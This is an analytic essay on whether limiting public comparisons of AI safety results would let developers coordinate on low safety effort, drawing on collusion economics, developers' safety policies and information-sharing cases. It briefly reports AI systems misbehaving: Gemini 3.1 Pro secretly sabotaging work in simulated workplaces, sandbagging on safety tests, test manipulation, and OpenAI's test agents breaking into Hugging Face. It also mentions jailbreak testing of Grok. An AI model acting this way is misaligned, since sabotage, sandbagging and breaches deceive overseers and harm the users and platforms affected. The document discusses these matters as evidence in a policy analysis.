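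Safety results also depend on how testers access a model. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without the filters a company might add. This is a reasonable way to imitate a determined attacker, but the index may understate the safety of a product that combines an open-weight model with good filters.

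The samples are also small, and Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are not enough to rank models. By their paper's statistical method, a model that secretly interfered in none of its 20 runs could still do so up to 16 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate could be anywhere from 34 to 74 percent. The experiment therefore separates Gemini from the models that showed no secret interference, but it cannot rank those models against each other. The researchers had also refined the scenario by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might have done worse in scenarios refined on them.

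Developers have started to work on common measures. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It resembles the one security specialists use for software flaws, and it takes into account what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. A common scale would help buyers only if developers or outside testers published results that used it.

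### Do the reasons for restriction justify a limit on naming rivals?

People who test AI models have good reasons to control some of the information they produce. Three of the most important are to prevent misleading claims, to keep developers from training their models to pass the test, and to avoid giving attackers useful details.

Misleading claims are a risk because results depend heavily on the choice of test. MLCommons cautions that a good AILuminate grade does not mean a model is safe, only that the test did not find a critical weakness. But a developer that advertised its grade as proof of safety would mislead customers even if it mentioned no competitor. The remedy is to require accurate claims with enough detail about the test, as MLCommons does for official grades. Naming a rival may help, because the rival then has a reason to check the claim, as in Barigozzi and Peitz's model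 of comparative advertising.

MLCommons has a good reason to ban unofficial results, because without the ban a developer could test a chatbot repeatedly and publish only its best grade. MLCommons says the benchmark's results vary considerably depending on which prompts it includes. If a chatbot had a 10 percent chance of getting a higher grade than it deserved in each test, a developer that ran ten independent practice tests would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one such grade. A rule requiring developers to disclose every run would also prevent this, and would let independent researchers publish. But it would be harder to enforce, because MLCommons could not easily tell whether a developer had left out some runs.

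Training to the test is a reason to keep the questions secret. If the questions become public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well without being any safer. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason but publishes the results by name. Even when the questions are secret, a developer that focuses on one score may still find ways to raise it without improving safety, much as cigarette makers did when they competed on machine-measured tar levels. This is a reason to use several tests and change them regularly, which evaluators could do whether or not they publish developers' names.

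Of these reasons, only the danger of helping attackers applies to naming the models. Testers can leave out the wording of a successful jailbreak, and FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks entirely, but its leaderboard still shows that Grok was the cheapest of the four models to break. FAR.AI expects attackers to try other models when one refuses, and a public ranking could save them some time.

Publishing the ranking may save attackers little time. Some of the jailbreaks that worked on Grok used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes, and an attacker can try several models without knowing their rank. Publication also pressures the developer of the weakest model to fix it. The risk of helping attackers could justify giving a developer time to repair a serious weakness before a tester names its model, as security researchers often do with software flaws. It is a much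 weaker reason to keep the name secret permanently, especially since every weakness FAR.AI found already had a known defence.

Some of the contract clauses seem meant to protect commercial interests. Fireworks AI's terms list benchmarking with other uses of the service "to our detriment or disadvantage", and SpaceXSI's confidentiality clause covers its prices as well as its models' performance. Companies may have legitimate reasons for such clauses, but those reasons don't depend on whether a comparison is accurate or dangerous.

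### Who could restrict comparisons

The existing rules are scattered and fairly easy to avoid, but a broader restriction could come from several places:

- A legislature could ban comparative claims about AI safety or require official approval for them. A court could do the same to a single company, as one did to Cruz Verde in Chile.
- A developer can use its contracts to stop customers from testing its models or publishing the results. These terms bind only those who accept them, but a rival may have to accept them to get access to the model.
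- The owner of a benchmark can control who publishes its results and how, as MLCommons does. Testers who dislike the rules can use another benchmark.
- A government tester could give developers their results on condition that they keep them confidential. Customers would then learn nothing from the tests, and what rivals learned would depend on whether the tester shared results among them.
- Developers could agree not to compare their models publicly, as the carmakers did with recycling, or each could stop in the expectation that the others would too. Outside testers could still publish comparisons unless contracts or benchmark rules prevented them.

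## Does the pricing argument carry over to safety testing?

The pricing argument carries over only in part. If customers could no longer compare how safe AI models are, each developer would gain less by being safer than its rivals, and developers might find it easier to hold to a low level of safety effort. But if customers cared little enough about safety, each developer would choose low effort even without coordinating.

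### A shared low level of effort

In the price version, firms coordinate on a high price, and a firm cheats by charging less. In the safety version, developers coordinate on low safety effort, and a developer cheats by making its model safer and proving this to customers. Its rivals punish it by matching its effort. Customers then have no reason to switch, and every developer bears the extra cost.

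In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn 100 per period if both choose low effort. High effort costs 30. If only one developer chooses high effort and it can prove its lead, it takes s from its rival.

| | Rival makes low effort | Rival makes high effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer makes low effort** | 100 each | Developer 100 − s, rival 70 + s |
| **Developer makes high effort** | Developer 70 + s, rival 100 − s | 70 each |

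If both start at low effort, a developer that switches to high effort gains s − 30 until its rival responds. If the rival then makes high effort in every later period, each earns 70 instead of 100, so the reward for adherence is 30. The patience threshold is

(s − 30) / (s − 30 + 30) = 1 − 30/s.

At s = 70, the threshold is 0.57, the same as in Salop's example, because the temptation to cheat and the reward for adherence are again 40 and 30. If a comparison restriction reduced s to 40, the threshold would fall to 0.25, so developers who are much less patient could keep their effort low.

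Below s = 30, a developer that was the only one to make high effort would lose money even if its rival never responded. Low effort is then each developer's best choice, which Ivaldi and colleagues call individual rivalry. A restriction that reduced s from 70 to 20 could therefore lower safety without any coordination.

A restriction would also reduce the profit a developer loses by being the first to move from high effort to low. If both developers are making high effort, the first to cut back earns 100 − s instead of 70 until the other follows. That is 30 at s = 70 but 60 at s = 40, so at the lower value it could wait much longer for the other to cut back.

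### Fixed and variable effort

When two sellers offer identical products, restricting comparisons doesn't change how patient they must be to coordinate on price, because it reduces the gain from undercutting and the loss from a price war in the same proportion. In the safety example, the restriction reduces only the gain. Competing over safety remains just as expensive, because high effort costs 30 whether or not customers respond to it.

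Some safety costs are the same whether or not customers value the safety measure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, which does not depend on what customers think of the monitoring.

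However, the threshold moves only because effort in the example is all or nothing. Suppose instead that developers can choose any amount of effort, that e units cost e²/2, and that each unit of lead over a rival gains the developer r at the rival's expense. A developer then does best by choosing r units of effort, whatever its rival does.

| | r = 8 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort when developers compete | 8 | 4 |
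| Gain from making that effort alone | 64 − 32 = 32 | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| Cost to each when both make it | 32 | 8 |
| Patience threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The threshold no longer depends on how strongly customers respond. When customers respond less, competing developers put less effort into safety, so competition is a weaker punishment. The restriction still halves safety effort if the developers are competing, but it doesn't make coordination easier.

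Real safety work involves both all-or-nothing choices and choices of degree. OpenAI's rules require a whole set of safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, which is close to all or nothing. A developer can much more freely vary the hours it spends looking for jailbreaks. The fall from 0.57 to 0.25 therefore probably overstates how much a restriction would help developers coordinate.

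### Would rivals take longer to notice?

A restriction might also make it harder for developers to notice when a rival increases its effort. If it lengthened the detection lag from one period to four, the threshold at s = 40 would be 0.25^(1/4), or 0.71, compared with 0.57 without the restriction, so coordination would become harder overall. The threshold would be 0.50 with a lag of two periods and 0.63 with a lag of three. The longer lag would outweigh the weaker response from customers only if it reached about three periods.

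Such a long lag seems unlikely for models already on the market. A developer can buy access to a rival's model and test it privately, as Anthropic's researchers have done. A rule against publishing the results would not prevent this, but a contract that banned testing might, which is one reason to distinguish the two kinds of rule.

Developers cannot test each other's internal work in this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a plan to keep logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and other problems. A rival could not learn how well this works by questioning Claude. Rivals mostly have to rely on what Anthropic publishes, and Anthropic redacts sensitive details from its risk reports.

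Internal safety testing that rivals can't see is usually invisible to customers too, so it doesn't win the developer any business. The main exception is when a developer privately shows its evidence to a large customer, such as a bank or a government agency. This would resemble the secret discounts in Stigler's theory. A restriction on public comparison might encourage this, although private disclosure would reach fewer customers than public results could.

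Developers may also be slow to respond after they detect a rival's improvement. A seller can match a price cut the same day, but a developer may need months to train a safer model or build better safeguards. In the example, a slow response has the same effect as slow detection because both let the first developer keep its lead for longer. If a rival always needs four periods to catch up, the threshold is 0.87 at s = 70 and 0.71 at s = 40. In that case, a restriction that reduced s would make coordination easier again.

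A rule that limits only publicity is therefore more likely to reduce the gain from customers than to lengthen the detection lag. A longer lag would matter more if the rule also stopped developers from testing each other's models, or if developers competed over safety mostly in private negotiations with large customers.

### Do customers choose on safety?

The argument depends on s, and there is little direct evidence of how many customers would switch to a safer model. The number probably depends on who an unsafe model would harm. A company has an obvious reason to avoid an AI agent that might sabotage its work, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in simulated workplaces created by Lynch and colleagues. It has less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon.

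The most serious risks fall mainly on people other than the customer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nearly all the victims would have had no part in choosing the model. Some customers may even prefer weaker safeguards, because strict ones sometimes block legitimate requests.

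Earlier cases fit this distinction. Smokers, who bore the risk themselves, bought low-tar cigarettes, while individual car buyers seem to have had little interest in whether their cars could be recycled. A restriction on comparing AI models would probably weaken competition over how reliably the models behave for the customer more than competition over how well they resist misuse by others.

Anthropic has tried to make safety a selling point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company wanted to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" and so create a race to the top. But he had also become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. This suggests that competition had not produced as much caution as he wanted, though it doesn't show how customers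 responded.

Other industry statements suggest that customers do not reward caution enough to cover its cost, at least when caution means slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors.

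If these accounts are right, s is below the cost of slowing down, so each developer is hurrying because of competition. A restriction on comparison would not help them coordinate on hurrying, since each would hurry anyway. But the accounts are about the pace of development, and customers may respond differently to better safeguards on a finished model. Companies also have an interest in blaming competition for risks they choose to take.

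Both companies have nevertheless accepted delays. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and described the pause as a competitive disadvantage.

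In the example, no developer would do this if s were below the cost. Real developers have other reasons to make an effort, such as avoiding lawsuits and preventing a disaster, and their leaders may care about safety. If these reasons were worth 20 per period to a developer, high effort would in effect cost it 10 instead of 30, and its threshold at s = 40 would be 0.75 instead of 0.25. Developers that care about safety for its own sake would find it harder to coordinate on low effort.

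### Unreliable tests

Everyone reads a price the same way, but safety has to be inferred from tests. The example assumes that a developer can prove its model is safer. Suppose instead that a test ranks the safer model first only 80 percent of the time, and that customers always believe the result. The safer developer loses as much from a wrong result as it gains from a right one, so at s = 70 its expected gain is (0.8 − 0.2) × 70 = 42, and the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.29. If the test is right 70 percent of the time, the expected gain is 28, which is less than the cost of the effort.

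Unreliable tests therefore have much the same effect as a restriction. The less reliable today's comparisons are, the less incentive a restriction would remove. AI models can also make tests less reliable. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, among the capabilities it is studying. Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

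A developer might also improve its score without making its model safer. If this cost 5 instead of 30, the threshold at s = 70 would be 1 − 5/70, or 0.93, so developers would find it very hard to coordinate on low scores. They would compete vigorously, but scores would rise much more than safety. The tar derby had a similar weakness because it relied on machine measurements. Restricting comparisons of such scores would therefore do less harm than the example implies.

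Test results can mislead rivals as well as customers. A developer that sees a rival's score improve may not know whether the rival made a serious effort, trained its model on similar questions or got lucky. Firms in Green and Porter's model face a similar problem when they see a low price but can't tell whether someone has cheated. Private testing reduces the uncertainty, because a developer can repeat its tests or design new ones the rival has not prepared for.

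### Unequal developers

Coordination is harder when effort costs developers different amounts. Suppose that high effort costs one developer 20 and the other 40. At s = 70, their patience thresholds are 0.71 and 0.43, respectively. Both must be patient enough for coordination to last, so whether it can last depends on the developer with the lower cost, whose threshold is higher.

A restriction could then end coordination. If it reduced s to 35, the lower-cost developer would earn 115 by choosing high effort alone. Its rival would stay at low effort, because that would earn it 65, compared with 60 for matching the effort. The lower-cost developer could therefore keep its lead indefinitely, and however patient it was, it would prefer that to the 100 it would earn if both chose low effort. In this case, customers respond strongly enough to reward one developer for making its model safer, but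 too weakly to make the other catch up.

Developers do seem to be unequal, at least in their results. FAR.AI's July tests found Grok's safeguards far cheaper to defeat than those of the Claude and GPT models. But the cost of achieving those results is private. xAI may have spent less on safeguards or found the same safeguards harder to build.

With more than two developers, the formula still holds if s is the total one developer can take from all its rivals. A developer with more rivals probably has more customers to win, which raises the threshold, much as additional sellers do in the price examples.

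### Fast-changing models

Rapid change makes future profits less certain. If a developer sees a 35 percent chance each period that a new model or competitor will overturn the market, it will value next period's profits at no more than 65 cents on the dollar. At 65 cents, developers can sustain coordination if the threshold is 0.57 but not if it is 0.71. The thresholds in the price examples looked easy to meet because an established firm can usually expect to be in business next year with similar products and rivals.

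But frequent releases also give developers more opportunities to observe and respond to one another. In 2025, OpenAI said that it could deploy better models more often than ever. If a period is the time between releases, shorter periods mean that a developer loses its lead sooner and waits less time for future profits.

Change also makes it harder for developers to agree tacitly on what low effort means. Salop's firms have to find a new common price whenever costs or demand change, but they already agree on what a price is. Safeguards that are adequate for one AI model may be inadequate for the next, and developers are still revising their own definitions. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of the updates changed how it decides whether AI has begun to automate research.

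### Open-weight rivals

Developers of open-weight models may weaken competition over safety even if they don't coordinate with anyone. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards. If strict safeguards drove some customers to open-weight models, a developer making high effort would lose those customers' business on top of the original cost of 30. If the lost business were worth 10, the total cost would be 40. The threshold at s = 40 would then be 1 − 40/40, or zero, and neither developer would gain by making high effort.

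The effect depends on how closely open-weight models match the best closed ones. If they are much less capable, few customers will switch to them. Open-weight models could also increase s, if companies that worry about them will pay more for a model with a safety record.

Closed developers could not easily punish an open-weight developer for departing from a common standard. Some open-weight developers earn little from each use of their models, so they may have little to lose if rivals become safer. A closed developer that reduced its effort in response to an open-weight release also could not expect this to reverse the release, since copies would remain in circulation.

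### How OpenAI's adjustment clause works

The adjustment clauses in developers' safety policies are AI's closest equivalent to the meeting-competition clauses in sales contracts. OpenAI added one in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had focused on this line.

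The full clause is narrower. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". It may then lower its safeguards in the relevant area only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and release evidence that they are.

To use the clause, OpenAI would therefore need to know:

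- whether the rival's system had reached the same level of dangerous capability
- whether the rival's safeguards were comparable to its own
- whether its own reduced safeguards would still be stronger.

Testing a released model could answer much of this. But the clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. For those, OpenAI would have to rely on the rival's disclosures, leaks or guesswork.

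A strict restriction on comparisons would interfere with this clause, because OpenAI could not easily show that it was still more protective than a rival without comparing the two companies' safeguards. The restriction could therefore make it harder for OpenAI to lower its requirements openly, or give the company an excuse to publish less evidence when it did.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without triggering the clause. When an internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews a model's safeguards, it considers the risk already posed by other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them. With fewer public comparisons, the group would have less evidence and might think rivals are safer or less safe than they are.

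OpenAI may have changed the clause since then. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Anthropic's changes of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

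On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current text, Anthropic describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

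Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, so it can fall short of them without first showing that a rival has weaker safeguards. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies only after OpenAI has confirmed something about a rival.

Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on competitors. If it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop" a similarly capable model, it will delay its development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and will again delay if necessary. And if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard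 that Anthropic could match at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost", it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model.

These conditions would be hard to verify. The first two require Anthropic to know what competitors will soon develop, and the third requires it to estimate what a safeguard cost someone else. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information and will have to use judgment. A restriction on comparing safety evaluations would make it easier to conclude that the evidence was too weak for a commitment to apply.

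### Other developers' policies

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is more general than those OpenAI lists, so rivals have less idea of how Google DeepMind would respond. Google DeepMind may have changed the wording since then.

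A policy can also depend on rivals through how it measures danger. Meta's February 2025 framework placed a model in the most serious category only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Once a competitor released a model with the same abilities, Meta's model might no longer qualify, and Meta would not have to announce an adjustment.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this in some of their definitions by comparing a model with an earlier baseline, which a rival's release does not change. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns expertise that would have been scarce if the only AI models were those of 2023.

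| Policy | What the rival does | How the developer may or must respond | What the developer has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the rival's | The rival's capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026, when leading | Is not close to a similarly capable model | Must contain catastrophic risk, delaying if necessary | The rival's unreleased work |
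| Anthropic, July 2026, when rivals are safe | Shows that it has contained catastrophic risk | Must match or exceed the rival's risk reduction, delaying if necessary | Safety at every comparable competitor |
| Anthropic, July 2026, better safeguard | Introduces a much better safeguard | Must make a significant effort to match it, if the cost is comparable | The safeguard's effectiveness and cost |
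| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Does not adopt similar measures | May not adopt its own | Which measures other developers have adopted |

### Matching up and matching down

A meeting-competition clause can keep prices high because a rival gains no customers by undercutting a seller that has promised to match its price. When developers are coordinating on low safety effort, making a model safer is the equivalent of undercutting. The closest equivalent of the clause is therefore a promise to match a rival's better safeguards, as Anthropic makes, and not OpenAI's option to lower its safeguards after a rival does.

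If Anthropic could match any improvement immediately, a rival that made a high effort would earn 70 instead of 70 + s, so it would have no commercial reason to try. In practice, this deterrent is probably weak, because Anthropic needs time to discover and copy an improvement, and a rival that cares about safety for other reasons might be encouraged to know that Anthropic would follow. In that case, the commitment would raise safety at both companies, as Anthropic intends.

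OpenAI's clause is more like a promise to follow a rival's price increase. In the example, a developer that cuts its effort first loses customers until the other cuts too. If it expects OpenAI to follow, it has less reason to worry about losing customers. But OpenAI has to remain more protective, so some customers who care about safety would still have a reason to leave the rival. The clause might discourage a rival from cutting its effort if developers were holding to a high common standard.

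Both clauses are also less credible than a contract. Salop points out that a sales contract binds a firm because courts will enforce it, and that customers who can collect damages have a reason to watch for breaches. OpenAI's clause only permits it to respond. Anthropic's board can change its policy on the recommendation of the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, if the company publishes the new version by the date it takes effect. A rival deciding whether to invest in safety has less reason to count on Anthropic's response than a seller has to count on a competitor's signed promise to match its price.

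## Would shared evaluation channels undo the effect?

A shared evaluation channel gives several developers' safety results to developers, a joint body or a government tester. It would undo the effect of a comparison restriction only if customers also received the results. If only developers received them, each would quickly notice when a rival became safer, but customers still couldn't reward the rival for it. Developers could then more easily keep to a low level of safety effort.

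### Adding a channel to the safety example

In the safety example, a high effort costs a developer 30, and s is the profit it takes from its rival by being the only one to make that effort. A restriction that reduced s from 70 to 40 and lengthened the detection lag from one period to four would raise the patience threshold from 0.57 to 0.71. The table adds channels with different audiences.

| Who learns of a safety improvement | s | Periods before the rival notices | Patience threshold |
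|---|---|---|---|
| Few customers, and the rival slowly (restriction, no channel) | 40 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Few customers, but the rival quickly (private channel) | 40 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Customers and the rival quickly (published, named results) | 70 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Customers quickly, but the rival slowly | 70 | 4 | 0.87 |

A private channel makes coordination easiest because it removes only the part of the restriction that hindered it. Publishing named results restores the 0.57 of a market without a restriction. This is lower than the 0.71 under a restriction that keeps rivals uninformed, so publication would make coordination easier than that restriction would. But this is a poor argument for secrecy, since a restriction can lower safety even without coordination.

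Informing customers but not rivals gives the highest threshold. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe something similar as the ideal for competition policy but call it largely a caricature, because information rarely reaches every buyer without also reaching the sellers.

A private channel would make less difference for released models, which rivals can already test, because the restriction alone brings the threshold close to 0.25. It would matter most for unreleased models and internal security.

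### When customers and rivals both learn more

Published results inform both customers and rivals, which has opposite effects on coordination. In *Collusion in Markets with Imperfect Price Information on Both Sides*, Schultz (2017) modelled a market where each consumer and each firm notices a price only some of the time. As in Schultz's earlier model, coordination became easier when firms noticed prices more often and harder when consumers did. Under two standard models of how information spreads, greater openness on both sides helped competition if firms were easier to inform than consumers, probably because such firms already know most of what their rivals are doing, so the extra openness mainly informs consumers.

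Garrod and Olczak (2021), in *Supply- vs. Demand-Side Transparency*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms can't see each other's prices, only an ambiguous signal such as a sudden loss of sales. They respond to a bad signal with a temporary price war, as in Green and Porter's model. When more customers compare prices, a firm gains more by cheating, so the firms need longer price wars to deter it and earn less from coordinating. When firms monitor each other better, they have fewer false alarms and shorter price wars, so they earn more. If monitoring is almost perfect, false alarms are so rare that the length of a price war hardly matters. Informing customers then barely reduces coordinated profits, so the effect of informing rivals dominates.

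Schultz's main analysis has no price wars, which explains part of the difference. Garrod and Olczak's main results also concern how much firms earn by coordinating, not how patient they must be. Their general formulas cover both, and they can be applied to the safety example. Let α be the chance of a false alarm in any period and β the chance that a rival detects a real increase in effort. The most that each developer can earn per period by coordinating on low effort is then

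100 − (s − 30) × α/(β − α),

as long as both are patient enough.

| | s = 70 | s = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor monitoring (α = 5%, β = 55%)** | Profit 96.0, threshold 0.75 | Profit 99.0, threshold 0.41 |
| **Good monitoring (α = 1%, β = 91%)** | Profit 99.6, threshold 0.60 | Profit 99.9, threshold 0.27 |

If developers have poor monitoring and are under a restriction, a channel that publishes everyone's results would raise the most they can earn by coordinating from 99.0 to 99.6, but it would also raise the patience threshold from 0.41 to 0.60. Very patient developers would gain slightly, while developers that value a dollar next period at 50 cents today could no longer coordinate. If monitoring is already good, publication would slightly lower the maximum profit and more than double the threshold.

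Customers can also unintentionally alert rivals to a price cut. In one of Garrod and Olczak's examples, firms monitor each other only through their own sales and become suspicious when every buyer chooses the same seller. With four buyers, this happens by chance 12.5 percent of the time. If one seller undercuts the other, all four choose the same one 32 percent of the time when half of buyers compare prices and 66 percent of the time when 80 percent do. By their formula, the most each firm can earn by coordinating rises from 34 to 41, out of a possible 50. AI developers depend less on this kind of evidence, since they can test each other's models.

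### When governments published prices

Publishing prices can help sellers, as Denmark's competition authority inadvertently showed in the early 1990s. It suspected that some buyers of ready-mixed concrete were paying too much while others received confidential discounts, so it began publishing the prices that individual firms had actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped that buyers would demand better deals. According to Overgaard and Møllgaard, who studied the case with Svend Albæk, average prices instead rose by 15 to 20 percent in less than six months, although inflation was 1 to 2 percent a year and input costs were stable or falling.

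Concrete can travel only 20 to 30 kilometres, and only four firms competed around Aarhus. Their prices varied widely at first but had converged after a year of published prices. The firms also stopped giving large individual discounts, since each could now see the others' prices. Tacit coordination is the most likely explanation, although the evidence comes from one industry before and after a single change. Overgaard and Møllgaard also cite studies in which a law requiring American railways to disclose contracts raised the cost of shipping grain.

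The Danish authority published information that rivals had not been able to get themselves. Publishing tests of released AI models would give rivals much less new information, but disclosing details of internal safety work would be more like the Danish case, especially if few customers used those details.

A broader test comes from Chile, where the government introduced online disclosure of petrol prices in stages. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compares places where disclosure had started with places where it hadn't. Disclosure raised stations' margins by 9 percent on average, though drivers' bills rose by a smaller percentage because the margin is only part of the price. Margins rose least, and in some places fell, where people searched for prices most.

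According to an article in ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, the benefit also depends on what customers already knew. When Germany required fuel stations to disclose prices, the effect was larger for petrol than for diesel, even though diesel drivers used a price-comparison app more. The effect was probably smaller for diesel because those drivers were already better informed.

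Publication therefore seems to work best when it reaches poorly informed customers and gets them to act, as the comparisons of Israeli supermarkets seem to have done. A public archive of AI safety results could be much less useful if customers had to read hundreds of thousands of words of system cards to compare models, while each developer could pay specialists to do it.

### Giving customers what rivals already share

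In 2014, Australia's competition regulator was concerned that petrol retailers were using an online service, Informed Sources, to exchange prices. According to Garrod and Olczak, the solution was to make the same information available to consumers. In their model, this should help competition because the retailers learn nothing new. But the benefit should be smaller where retailers already monitor each other closely, as these probably did.

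Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied the aftermath of what appears to be the same petrol antitrust settlement. Price competition weakened after one retailer lost access to detailed, frequently updated data on its rivals' prices. They argue that a retailer that cannot see its rivals' prices can more credibly commit to its own, which leads to higher margins. The retailer's loss of data may have outweighed any benefit of informing consumers, so this result doesn't show that informing them was a mistake.

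The petrol evidence suggests that taking one company out of a channel may not restore competition. AI channels also have uneven membership. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, but not xAI. But safety effort changes more slowly than petrol prices, so a developer outside the channel would have more time to find out what its rivals were doing.

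In 2016, the UK's competition authority took the opposite approach in the cement market, prohibiting some price announcements and restricting the publication of sales data. It recognised that customers might have benefited from this information, but thought that it had mainly helped producers coordinate.

### The Agri Stats case

The American case against Agri Stats involves a channel that served sellers but excluded buyers. Agri Stats collects data from the accounting systems of large meat processors, checks it, and sends back reports on the industry's prices, costs and output. According to the complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026), its sales reports ranked each processor's prices against competitors' prices for the same products. The reports were only "loosely anonymized", and processors had to submit complete data to receive them.

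Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to restaurants, grocery stores and other buyers. When a restaurant group asked for access, an Agri Stats employee replied that granting it "would not be prudent", because the group could use the figures to negotiate with Tyson, a processor. The processors used the reports to reassure themselves about each other. In 2009, the chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors that the company had no reason to expand production, because Agri Stats' information showed that nobody else was going to.

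The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) cites an analysis by its economic expert, Marc Rysman. Chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product that Agri Stats reports showed was cheap as to cut the price of one they showed was expensive. After accounting for other factors, Rysman found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent when processors stopped taking part in the reports. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent when Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6 percent when it stopped.

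These are the plaintiffs' estimates, and the case settled before a trial could test them. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) reports that Agri Stats argued that no empirical evidence showed market-wide price increases and that its reports resembled ordinary benchmarking, which can improve efficiency. Agri Stats had also suspended its pork and turkey reports because of private antitrust lawsuits, which could have made processors more cautious about prices even if the reports had continued.

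The proposed settlement, which the Justice Department announced on 7 May 2026, bans the sales reports and most data about individual companies, and requires the remaining information to be at least 45 days old on average. Agri Stats must also sell most of its reports to any interested buyer. On 18 May, the court ordered the company to follow these terms while the settlement awaits final approval, which the court does not appear to have given yet. In a separate case brought by consumers, a judge approved a settlement on 1 September that included changes to Agri Stats' conduct but no cash (Vickers, 2026, *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*).

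Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, objects that Agri Stats can still send consultants to competing processors, with only an unenforceable commitment not to give advice on prices. If so, the company could still informally pass on some of the information it can no longer publish.

The Justice Department considers an information exchange more dangerous when the information is sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable, and when only one side of the market receives it. A private channel that gave AI developers each other's latest audited safety scores would have all these features. A warning about a new jailbreak would be recent and detailed, but developers could learn little from it about how much a rival was spending on safety.

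### What AI developers share now

The Frontier Model Forum's channel is private, and customers do not receive what members share through it. In March 2025, the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and new capabilities that could be dangerous. It did not publish the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much detail members must provide or whether they exchange full test results. The jailbreak severity scale that the forum proposed in November 2026 could make both private and public reports easier to compare.

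In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. The evaluation was private until August, when both companies published the results and named the models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in simulated tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

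Customers and rivals could read these reports, so the joint evaluation was close to a channel that publishes named results. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 earlier that month, so a customer choosing between the companies' newest models was reading about older ones.

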